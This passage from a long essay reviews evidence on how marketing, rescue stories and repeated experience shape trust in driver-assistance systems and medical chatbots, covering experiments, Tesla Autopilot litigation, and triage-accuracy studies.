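| Hands away from the wheel, all four stretches | 88% | 77% |
| Feet away from the pedals, all four stretches | 70% | 54% |
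| Took more than 5 seconds to retake the wheel | 23% | 6% |
| Knew after the drive that the system could not detect vehicles alongside | 44% | 84% |

The differences in hand and foot behaviour were statistically significant. They show that emphasis changed reliance, but not that it caused overreliance, because Super Cruise permits hands-free driving and both groups had been told so. Where the drivers looked would be better evidence of overreliance, but Singer and Jenness did not analyse that.

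The evidence on slow responses is weak, although they look more worrying. They amount to roughly nine people against two. Singer and Jenness had chosen four seconds as the limit for a safe response, and at that limit the difference between the names was not significant (p = 0.22). AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), the fact sheet for the public, gives the five-second result without this caution. The researcher in the car also affected the times by telling slow drivers to take the wheel. Some drivers may have waited because the expert beside them seemed calm.

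The last row of the table shows the clearest sign of miscalibrated trust. All the training material stated that the system could not respond to vehicles at the sides, yet more than half of the AutonoDrive group still believed after the drive that it could. Someone with that belief might do nothing when a truck drifts into their lane, as the truck did in Brown's clip.

### What half an hour of driving changed

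Singer and Jenness expected the drive to bring the two groups closer together, and it partly did: afterwards they differed on three of the eight collision questions instead of all eight. This was because the DriveAssist group had become more confident on five of them, while the AutonoDrive group's answers had not changed significantly. The DriveAssist group had been better informed before the drive, but it picked up some of the other group's mistakes. Before the drive, 27 percent of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high, and afterwards 62 percent did.

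This is probably because the route was a quiet highway in dry daylight, and almost nothing happened that could have shown people that their beliefs were wrong. Singer and Jenness suggest that people formed a good general impression of the system and applied it to situations they had never encountered.

The demonstrations had a similar effect. People who had watched a researcher use the system for about six miles kept their feet away from the pedals for 79 percent of the sampled time, compared with 58 percent after the booklet and 49 percent after the video. They were also the least likely to retake the wheel within four seconds, a significant difference. Yet they answered most questions about the system's abilities much as the others did. The demonstration seems to have made people more comfortable without changing what they said the car could do, so a company that quizzed its customers on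 the system's abilities might see no problem. However, only 70 percent knew one important limit, that the system would steer only on limited-access highways, compared with 97 percent of those who had read the booklet or watched the video.

Singer and Jenness changed the name, wording, pictures and tone together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. After the drive, 42 percent of the AutonoDrive group thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11 percent of the DriveAssist group. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognise it as misleading, but the 42 percent who found the name misleading may not have been the people who overestimated the car.

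Surveys come closer to isolating the effect of a system's name. Singer and Jenness cite one by Eric Teoh, published in 2020, in which people were more likely to think it safe to do other things while driving with a system called "Autopilot" than with systems that had other names in use at the time. But "Autopilot" was already famous, so their answers may have reflected what they had heard about Tesla as well as the name itself.

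The study also had no group that received neutral material, so the gap between the groups could mean that AutonoDrive's enthusiastic description raised expectations, that DriveAssist's warnings lowered them, or both. The researchers noticed that many participants arrived expecting a car closer to driving itself, although the recruitment advertisement had only described what it could do. Some of the AutonoDrive group's mistakes may therefore be ones that ordinary drivers make before any company has told them anything.

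### When the groups practise different emergencies

An experiment by Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler, published in 2018, seems to show much more serious consequences. Forty people used a simulator of a car with conditional automation (SAE Level 3), in which the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks. Half had an introduction meant to promote trust, and half had one meant to lower it. Later, all had to take over to avoid an obstacle. The trust-promoted group took 1.15 seconds longer on average, and six of its members crashed, compared with none in the other group. The trust-promoted group had also spent less time looking at the road.

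FAAC's *Driver Research* describes three differences between the introductions. The trust-lowering video had an extra scene in which a driver takes over. The trust-lowering text said that people might have to take over at any time, while the other text said this was possible but unlikely. Finally, when people practised taking over, the trust-promoted group did so on an empty road, while the trust-lowered group had to avoid a broken-down car at short notice.

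FAAC calls these "truly tiny tweaks" to training, which is true of the video and the text but not of the practice. Souders, Agrawal and Peeta (2022) point out in *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance* that the trust-lowered group's practice resembled the emergency everyone faced later. That group may have avoided crashing because it had rehearsed, regardless of what it had read or watched.

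Souders and colleagues removed this difference. They gave 134 people the same practice and nearly the same video, which explained the levels of automation and what the simulated car could and could not do. The video ended for half of them with a reminder to watch for hazards and be ready to take over, and for the rest with a list of benefits that more advanced cars might bring in future, which the researchers intended to make people overestimate the simulated car. Neither the participants nor the experimenter who dealt with them knew which group each participant was in. Participants then made three drives while doing sums on a tablet, and each drive ended in a situation that might require them to take over.

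The ending made almost no difference. Two people in the reminder group and one in the benefits group had a collision. The benefits group took control an estimated 0.13 seconds sooner, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.38 seconds sooner to 0.11 seconds later, and the gap did not change noticeably between drives. A delay of more than a second, like the one in the earlier experiment, is therefore very unlikely here. The only clear difference was that the benefits group felt increasingly familiar with such systems, though even they rated themselves rather unfamiliar.

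Experience mattered more. Souders and colleagues calculated how many seconds each car was from hitting the obstacle at the closest point, and this margin grew by about 0.76 seconds with each drive. In the earlier experiment, the two groups differed by 0.93 seconds on the same measure. The situations differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one relevant practice drive could account for much of that gap.

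The experiment does not establish that promotional messages are harmless. The two endings did not produce a significant difference in trust, so the experiment could show little about the effects of such a difference. All participants had also just heard an accurate account of the car's limits and been told that their pay would depend partly on driving safely. The results for attention are less certain than those for taking over. The benefits group spent an estimated 14 percent less time looking at the road, but the true figure could be anywhere from 36 percent less to 15 percent more.

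### Ideal cars, bad news and newspaper articles

Other researchers have varied what people read or watch without putting them in charge of a car. *Expectation versus reality in the acceptance of self-driving cars* (2016) summarises an experiment in which the psychologist Michael Nees asked 288 adults to read about a friend or relative's first six months with an automated car. The car needed little or no help in the idealised story, while in the realistic one the owner watched it closely and occasionally stepped in. People who read the idealised story were more accepting of self-driving cars than those who read the realistic one and, according to Souders and colleagues, than a control group.

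The two stories described products of different quality. A car that drives itself is more useful than one that needs constant watching, so readers who preferred it were responding sensibly to what they had read. Their preference does not show that idealised publicity creates too much trust, although it is sometimes taken as evidence of this. Such publicity would mislead people if it described a car they could not buy, as Tesla's 2016 video did, but Nees did not test whether his readers would then watch the road less.

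*Cyclists' intentions to yield for automated cars at intersections* (Vlakveld, van der Kint and Hagenzieker, 2020) reports a much larger Dutch experiment, in which 1,009 regular cyclists watched one of three one-minute videos about automated cars. The positive video stressed the cars' benefits for road safety. The negative one explained that they were far from perfect and had already killed a vulnerable road user. The neutral one covered their history and how long they would take to become common. All three were accurate. The cyclists then watched 15 animations in which a car approached a junction where the cyclist had right of way, and chose whether to slow down or keep going.

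| Introductory video | Would slow down | Expected the car to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 36% | 75% |
| Neutral | 30% | 79% |
| Positive | 29% | 82% |

The negative video made people more cautious, but the positive one had no significant effect compared with the neutral one. A third of the animations showed an ordinary car, which dilutes the result. For the plain automated car, an average of about 48 percent of people would slow down after the negative video and 38 percent after each of the others, based on the published figures.

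Perhaps the cyclists had already heard so much praise of automated cars that another minute of it added nothing, while some had not heard about the death. The neutral video may also have been mildly encouraging, since it mentioned groundbreaking technical progress. A message from the car had a larger effect than any of the videos. When the car lit up a sign reading "GO" to show that it had detected the cyclist, 24 percent of the cyclists would have slowed down, compared with 41 percent for an automated car without the sign. The cyclists had been told what the sign meant, and it was always right.

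These results measure what cyclists intended to do, not how they behaved, and the cyclists were not supervising a system as a driver would. The results also don't show which group judged the cars more accurately, because a cyclist loses only a few seconds by slowing down for a car that is about to stop.

For *Trust in Automation as a Matter of Media Influence and Experience*, Feldhütter, Gold and colleagues in Munich gave 31 people two real newspaper articles and a video about highly automated driving, then put them in a simulator for 45 minutes. In one article, a journalist describes getting into an automated Audi nervously and growing confident as it drives without a mistake. The other covers risks and technical limits. The researchers analysed answers from 28 people, all aged between 21 and 28, whose trust did not change significantly after the articles and video or after the simulator.

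After reading the articles, participants rated automated driving as less comfortable and easier to use, so they did take in what they read. But the researchers chose the articles to be neutral as a set, and the enthusiastic and critical ones could have cancelled each other out. The lack of an increase in trust is therefore little evidence about the effect of advertising. The study also had no group that skipped the articles, and its 28 participants were too few to rule out a modest effect.

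### How much advertising does by itself

Singer and Jenness provide good evidence that emphasis can change what people believe about a car, even when everyone gets the same facts, and some evidence that it changes how people sit behind the wheel in the first half hour. The evidence that it makes people slower to take over is much weaker. The six crashes in the 2018 simulator experiment don't strengthen it, because the groups had practised different things. None of these experiments shows that advertising causes crashes.

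It is also unclear whether praise raises expectations or caution lowers them. Of the experiments with a neutral comparison, only Nees found that a favourable version had an effect, and that version described a better product. In the Dutch experiment, only the negative message had an effect. If the same is true for drivers, much of the gap between AutonoDrive and DriveAssist may come from the warnings. Toning down advertisements would then achieve less than stating the limits more forcefully.

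Real advertising could have a stronger effect than any of these materials, because it can run for years, omit the system's limits and come from a company the buyer admires. It could also have a weaker effect, because people skip and distrust advertisements, whereas the participants had to read or watch to the end and had reason to believe the researcher. Surveys of owners cannot easily show which is true, because people who already admire a car are more likely to seek out its videos.

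The experiments test whether a favourable introduction changes belief and behaviour, but none of them used a rescue. A near-miss save is a kind of favourable introduction, with more drama and usually less information. Given the AutonoDrive result, a rescue clip could plausibly leave people believing in abilities that the car's manual rules out.

### Testimonials and disclaimers

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against deceptive advertising and publishes guides on endorsements, which it revised in 2023. According to the guides, people who see a customer describe good results will probably assume that other customers can expect the same. If the company cannot show that they can, it should state clearly what results people generally get in the circumstances shown. The guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law. To act against a company, the FTC must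 still show that its advertisement was deceptive.

Until 2009, the guides accepted a disclaimer such as "results not typical" as sufficient. The FTC changed this after testing advertisements for dietary supplements and other products that displayed such disclaimers prominently. It tested that wording and a stronger version, which said that the testimonials came from a few people and that readers were unlikely to do as well. Neither did enough to stop readers from taking the testimonials as typical. The guides still allow for a company to use a disclaimer if it can prove with good evidence that the disclaimer works.

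Those tests did not involve cars or AI, but the AutonoDrive result resembles them. In both, people received accurate limits along with an enthusiastic message, and many came away with the wrong idea. A disclaimer that a rescue is "not typical" could also mean either that the car usually fails in such situations or that such situations are rare. Stating the typical result would mean reporting how often the car avoids a collision in comparable emergencies, which requires the total number of such emergencies, and rescue clips leave that out.

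The guides apply to advertisers, including customers whom a company pays or rewards. An owner who posts a dashcam clip unprompted is not advertising. That may change if the company promotes the clip, as Elon Musk did with Brown's and Elluswamy did with Spencer's, but most rescue clips spread without any company's help.

### Tesla's marketing in court

In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla's website said the features required active supervision, but the department argued that this contradicted the names and did not fix the problem. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was deceptive, and gave the company time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales. Tesla had avoided the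 suspension by February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

A regulator can object to a product name without proving that any particular buyer relied on it, but customers who sue as a group may have a harder task. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* covers a case in which buyers accuse the company of false promises about self-driving. Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to break up the group, arguing that nothing proves all the buyers saw the disputed statement on its website. Researchers who want to attribute overreliance to an advertisement also need to know who saw it.

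The best-known verdict so far concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

On 1 August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a death tied directly to the operation of Autopilot. It was the first American verdict to hold the company liable for such a death, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by WSHB, a law firm that defends companies. The jury assigned Tesla 33 percent of the blame and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages.

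Electrek emphasises that the jurors saw internal evidence from Tesla and considered how it had marketed Autopilot. They were also judging the car's design, so we can't tell from the verdict how much the marketing influenced them, or whether an advertisement led McGee to look away. He was reaching for a phone, which people also do in cars without automation. An experiment would need to test whether he would have done so at 62 mph in a car that he thought needed his attention.

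Later that month, Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in a decision published in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

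Several outside parties filed arguments on Tesla's side in July 2026. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects to making carmakers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to punish and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla owes roughly $43 million in compensation, so that limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million.

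## Stories of chatbots finding what doctors missed

People also credit AI with rescues in medicine, usually after a chatbot names a disease that doctors had missed. These stories are easier to verify than a dashcam clip of a near miss, because a biopsy or genetic test can confirm a diagnosis, while nobody can confirm that a truck would have hit the car. However, medical failures are harder to see than failures on the road, because a patient may never learn that a chatbot's reassurance was wrong.

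### Three rescues

Phoebe Tesoriere, a 23-year-old from Cardiff, said doctors had told her she had anxiety, depression and epilepsy. After a seizure and three days in a coma, she typed her symptoms into ChatGPT. According to pslhub's *ChatGPT 'uncovered woman's rare condition' after years of misdiagnosis*, the chatbot suggested several conditions, including hereditary spastic paraplegia, which she raised with her GP. Genetic testing confirmed it. OECD's *ChatGPT Aids in Correct Diagnosis of Rare Disease* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, credits the chatbot with contributing directly to the discovery. Tesoriere, her GP and the laboratory also contributed, since ChatGPT had suggested several conditions, and a list is more likely than a single answer to include the right one.

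Bethany Crystal, who runs a consulting business in New York, woke from a nap with red spots all over her legs. ChatGPT told her to get evaluated immediately because she might be at risk of bleeding. She turned out to have immune thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare disorder in which the immune system destroys the platelets that help blood clot. In Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026), she says she might not have reached the emergency room in time if the chatbot had been less insistent.

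Lauren Bannon doubted a specialist's diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis, and she later developed severe stomach pain. She entered months of symptoms and blood results into ChatGPT and asked what conditions mimic rheumatoid arthritis. It suggested Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid, and told her to ask for an antibody test. Her doctor resisted because her other thyroid results were normal, but she insisted, and the result was about six times the normal level. An endocrinologist then took over, a neck scan revealed two lumps, and a biopsy showed they were cancer. Fox News' *AI has put medicine in 'hyper speed,' Dr. Marc Siegel says* dates the cancer diagnosis to January 2025.

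Bannon believes the cancer would otherwise have spread. She may be right, since the antibody test led to the scan. But ChatGPT had suggested Hashimoto's, and doctors found the tumours while following up on that. Her case is good evidence that a chatbot can suggest a useful test, but not that it can detect thyroid cancer.

Even a positive test may be weak evidence that a chatbot found the cause of someone's symptoms. The Decoder's *ChatGPT helped identify a genetic MTHFR mutation* describes a popular Reddit post in which an anonymous user credited ChatGPT with explaining symptoms that had puzzled doctors for over a decade. The user said that 7 to 12 percent of people have the mutation. If ChatGPT suggested it to 100 people whose symptoms had some other cause, about ten would test positive, and each could sincerely report that ChatGPT had found the cause.

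### How OpenAI uses these stories

OpenAI published Bannon's story on its website as *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026), which ends with her words "It really saved my life." The company has published similar stories. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT helped Ben and Ashley Thompson advocate for their son Jack* (2026), a father in Tennessee calls ChatGPT "one of the things that has saved Jack's life". Doctors already knew Jack had a genetic condition that raises the risk of tumours. When he began waking with headaches and nausea, ChatGPT helped his father recognise that Jack needed an urgent MRI scan. The doctor agreed, and the scan found a brain tumour. The father also says ChatGPT did not replace doctors.

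OpenAI's *How Sid Sijbrandij used ChatGPT to move faster than cancer* goes further, claiming that a treatment process built with ChatGPT "ultimately saved his life". Sijbrandij co-founded the software company GitLab and had invested in one of the experimental therapies he received. Few patients could do the same, even with ChatGPT.

Patients' stories have also featured in product launches. A cancer patient spoke at OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI's Sam Altman touts benefit of GPT-5 for healthcare*. OpenAI also presented results there from HealthBench, a test it had created with 250 physicians. At a session on the launch of ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for medical questions, OpenAI's Kate Rouch described using ChatGPT to understand the research on her breast cancer. A colleague said at the same session that over 40 million people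 ask ChatGPT about health every day.

With that many users, even one rescue per million would give OpenAI 40 true stories a day, no matter how often the chatbot gave dangerous advice.

### What the stories leave out

Some failures do reach the public. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Michigan Public about an AI that advised a patient to try ivermectin, a drug for parasites, for testicular cancer. He said the drug probably wouldn't have hurt the patient, but missing treatment for a curable cancer would have. In another case, a 60-year-old man asked ChatGPT about cutting down on salt, then took sodium bromide and began to hallucinate.

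These mistakes came to light because somebody did something strange enough for a doctor to ask about. Someone whose chatbot tells them to wait and see does nothing unusual. If they get better, they will think the advice was right, and if they get worse months later, they may blame the disease. To see how many mistakes could go unnoticed this way, suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about puzzling symptoms, and 100 of them have a serious disease that their doctors missed.

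| What happens | People | What the public hears |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot names the disease and a test confirms it | 30 | A rescue |
| The chatbot names the disease but no doctor tests for it | 30 | Nothing, since nobody knows it was right |
| The chatbot reassures someone who has the disease | 40 | Usually nothing |
| The chatbot suggests a serious disease to someone without one | 500 | Usually nothing |

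Of the 560 people the chatbot alarms, only 60, or 11 percent, have the disease. A much worse chatbot that alarmed 2,000 healthy people would produce the same 30 rescues.

A correct diagnosis may also do little for a patient's health. Kyra, a 28-year-old American, had waited nearly 20 years for an explanation of her muscle weakness when researchers using an OpenAI model identified a rare muscle disease. The disease has no cure, and the diagnosis did not make her better, but a name can matter a great deal to a patient. "At the very least it's nice to have a name," she told ABC News in *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026).

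Her case is unusual because the number of cases the model was tried on is public. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) reports that researchers ran the model on 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve. Its leads helped experts and laboratories make 18 diagnoses (4.8 percent of cases). Doctors elsewhere had already made seven of these, though the research team's records did not show it, so 11 (2.9 percent) were new. This is a useful result for such difficult cases. But the researchers did not measure how much work the false leads caused, and if the model proposed an explanation for every patient, about 19 in 20 did not lead to a diagnosis. OpenAI warns that the study is not evidence that patients should use its models to diagnose themselves.

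ABC News wrote that researchers had reviewed the genetic data of 18 patients with AI, "cracking cases that stumped doctors for years". This wording makes it sound as if every attempt succeeded, when 18 of 376 did.

### What happens when ordinary people ask

Researchers who want to measure how much a chatbot helps the public have to include the people it fails. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) did this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomised trial with 1,298 participants. Each participant read medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked.

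| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had the medical knowledge, but participants often left important details out of their conversations with them. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants did not always include it in their answers.

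The trial helps explain how the rescue stories can be true without being typical. Bannon entered months of blood results and argued with her doctor. Jack Thompson's father recorded his son's appointments and fed the transcripts to a custom chatbot. The trial's participants were acting out an illness, so they may have tried less hard than a frightened patient would, and they could not notice symptoms that the scenario left out. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a new model's high score on its own would not show that its users do better, since GPT-4o and the others already scored highly on their own.

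What people tell a chatbot matters in other studies too. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete descriptions like those a patient might type. Experts and non-experts agreed that the answer was correct in only 31 percent of 94 cases. The test was strict because both groups had to agree, but the result is still far below 94.9 percent.

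### How often chatbots underrate emergencies

False reassurance is most dangerous in an emergency. Soon after ChatGPT Health came out in January 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested it on 60 written cases. They collected 960 answers by varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend played down the symptoms. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the chatbot underrated 52 percent of emergencies. The chatbot did well with obvious emergencies such as strokes, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). But in one asthma case, it noted early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting.

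In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) went through the released data and found that the 52 percent figure came from 33 of 64 answers about just four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. ChatGPT Health underrated 88 percent of the asthma emergencies and 16 percent of the diabetic ones, so the average doesn't reflect its performance on either condition.

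The original test also made the chatbot choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases to six newer models (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and changed how they asked.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies underrated |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter | 17% |
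| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | A letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

The patient-style message with a free-text answer is closest to ordinary use, and it has the highest failure rate. But every failing answer in that format advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. For one of the diabetic cases, the models typically advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. This counted as a failure to send the patient to hospital. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers thought such advice was appropriate, and also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department immediately.

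That is a fair defence of the models, but advice with several conditions gives the patient more to get right. The patient has to own a ketone meter or notice that they don't, and then act on the last part of the instruction. Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues had trouble with simpler conversations than that. A single-message test can't show whether a sick person would get to hospital.

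Newer models have not clearly done better at this task. On all 60 cases, the six models gave an acceptable answer 82 percent of the time with the original prompt, compared with 80 percent for ChatGPT Health. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The most accurate, o1-mini, scored 74 percent. Newer models showed no overall improvement, though reasoning models had become better at recognising problems that people can treat at home. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026), which tested a commercial model in Japanese, found that it kept underrating urgent symptoms even with settings that made its answers more consistent. Companies have released several generations of models since these tests, so the scores may be out of date.

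### Whether readers notice a bad answer

A wrong answer does less harm if the reader can tell that something is wrong. Patients find this hard because, as *What's the Difference?* (2026) points out, they have no training in weighing one possible diagnosis against another and so have little to check a chatbot's advice against.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how well lay readers judge medical answers. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI's answers. In the main experiment, 96 people rated a mix of the doctors' and GPT-3's answers without knowing the source of each.

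| Source of the answer | Called it valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Readers trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. They rated the high-accuracy answers only 0.2 points higher than the low-accuracy ones, while individual ratings typically varied by about a point. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had poor resolution, because it was barely higher for good answers than for bad ones.

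The paper's title overstates this result. "Low accuracy" covered any answer that most of the physicians rated "maybe" or worse, so it included answers that none of them had called wrong. Other physicians, rating the answers without knowing their source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors and the AI, so the doctors' answers were not a gold standard. Because the readers did not know which answers came from AI, the experiment could not show that they trust AI too much. In another experiment, with source labels, people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, which suggests some wariness of AI.

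The study does show that fluent writing can hide a poor answer. But all the participants were also imagining someone else's problem, and nobody had shown them a rescue story first. No one has tested whether reading about Bannon or Tesoriere would make people trust a bad answer more.

### The case for asking a chatbot

Some patients probably rely on chatbots too little. About half of people with rare diseases still have no clear genetic diagnosis after extensive testing, according to OpenAI, and doctors have little time for each patient. Wachter thinks the benefits of AI in health care will outweigh the dangers, if they don't already, largely because the American system cannot meet people's needs without it.

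Chatbots should be compared with what people would do without them, which is often to guess. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites four studies in which lay people judged how urgently a case needed care with 47 to 62 percent accuracy. Kopka and colleagues' best model scored 74 percent, though on different cases, and people using a chatbot may not reach that accuracy themselves.

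The same paper reports that a symptom checker, a program that asks a fixed series of medical questions, was right in 91 percent of real cases that had originally been triaged wrongly. Because the researchers selected only cases where the first judgement failed, almost any second opinion would look good by comparison. To find out whether the software beats people, they would also need to test it on cases that were triaged correctly the first time, since it might get some of those wrong. Stories of chatbots outdoing doctors involve the same selection, including the 2023 case reported by The Decoder in which a chatbot outdid 17 doctors in diagnosing a boy with chronic pain.

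None of these studies followed patients to see whether access to a chatbot left them healthier, so the net benefit is unknown. It probably depends heavily on what a patient asks. Tesoriere and Bannon asked what their doctors might have missed, then took the chatbot's suggestion to a doctor. If it had been wrong, a test would probably have shown that, though it would have meant some expense, time and worry. Someone who asks whether they need a doctor at all lacks this protection, because if the chatbot says no, nobody will test its answer. Patients with a long-unsolved illness may have good reason to use a chatbot more to look for missed diagnoses, but its successes there are a poor reason to trust it when it tells them to stay at home.

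## What repeated use and feedback do to trust

Someone who uses a system every day soon has far more evidence about it than one rescue or correct diagnosis provides. If a striking success has made them too trusting, this experience might correct that. Whether it does depends largely on how often the system fails and whether they can tell when it has.

In May 2016, the month Joshua Brown died, another Tesla driver, Chris Thomann, posted a video of his Model S running into the back of a van that had stopped on a busy European road. *Another Driver Blames Tesla For Autopilot Crash* (Reisinger, 2016) reports that the Tesla was following a black car, which swerved around the van, and that the Tesla then neither steered away nor stopped. Thomann complained that the collision warning came far too late and that the car sped up before he hit the brakes. Tesla told him that all the car's systems had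 worked as expected. He admitted that he could have reacted sooner, but wrote that "when the car slows down correctly 1,000 times, you trust it" to do so again.

### What 1,000 good stops prove

Thomann was probably using a round number, but if he really had counted 1,000 stops without a failure, that would be much better evidence than a clip. The good system in the earlier example, which handled 99 percent of events, would have only about one chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000 events without failing. Thomann could therefore be sure that his car did better than 99 percent at whatever kind of stop he had been counting.

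If the car fails at a constant rate *p* and each stop is independent of the others, the chance of 1,000 successful stops in a row is (1 − *p*)^1,000. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003, so at 95 percent confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a driver who makes 20 such stops a day would experience a failure about every 17 days.

The true rate could be far lower, since 3 in 1,000 is an upper limit. A middle estimate comes from assuming that a driver starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After 1,000 good stops, the chance that the next one goes well is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9 percent, so Thomann was right to expect the car to stop the next time. But the chance that the next 1,000 all go well is 1,001/2,001, or about 50 percent. A driver who gives up watching is relying on all of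 them going well, and at 20 stops a day, 1,000 stops take only 50 days.

Lowering the upper limit to one failure in 100,000 stops would take roughly 300,000 stops without a failure, or 41 years of driving for one person. A manufacturer could collect data on that many stops in a day from 15,000 cars.

The calculation also assumes that all stops are alike, and Thomann's last one may well have been different. A car following traffic mostly slows down behind a vehicle that is visibly slowing too. The van was already stationary, and it was directly ahead of the Tesla only after the black car moved aside. If one stop in 500 is like that, a driver will meet an average of two in 1,000 stops, and has a 14 percent chance of meeting none. Even if the car handles both, the upper limit on its failure rate for such stops is 78 percent. A software update causes a similar problem, because the driver's earlier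 stops are evidence about a program the car no longer runs.

### Learning the odds from experience

People who learn about a risk from their own experience tend to act as if rare events were even rarer than they are. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of options for small amounts of money. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons. Each click showed one random payoff, and they could click as often as they liked before choosing.

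One of these choices resembles a driver's. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points, like the small, constant effort of watching the road, or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who had learned by clicking. Each figure comes from only 25 students, but across all six pairs of options the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, each time in the direction Hertwig and colleagues had predicted.

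Small samples account for much of this. The median student clicked 15 times, or about seven times per button, and seven clicks leave a 48 percent chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten. In 78 percent of cases, students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. When the rare outcome was bad, students chose the option that carried it 92 percent of the time if they had seen it less often than expected, compared with 50 percent if they had seen it at least as often as expected.

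If a car fails on average once in 1,000 stops, about 37 percent of drivers will get through their first 1,000 stops without a failure. Those drivers will reasonably think the car is more reliable than it is.

Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that they might, but Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the effect goes beyond them. One experiment supports the second view. People chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to prefer the certain loss, as people usually do when they go by a description of the odds, but fewer than five uneventful rounds with feedback were enough to make them prefer the gamble. The two options had the same average loss, so neither choice was a mistake.

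If drivers trust the system too much only because they have seen too few failures, telling them the true failure rate should correct that. But if experience outweighs odds they already know, a published rate might lose its effect after a week of uneventful driving.

People who read about a rare event tend to make the opposite error and give it too much weight. Hertwig and colleagues use the example of a childhood vaccine after which about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. Parents who read that figure may worry more than a doctor who has vaccinated many children and never seen a seizure. This happens even when the odds are stated dryly, so it doesn't depend on vividness or ease of recall, though a memorable story could add to it. Similarly, someone who reads about a Tesla crash may overrate the risk, while an owner may underrate it.

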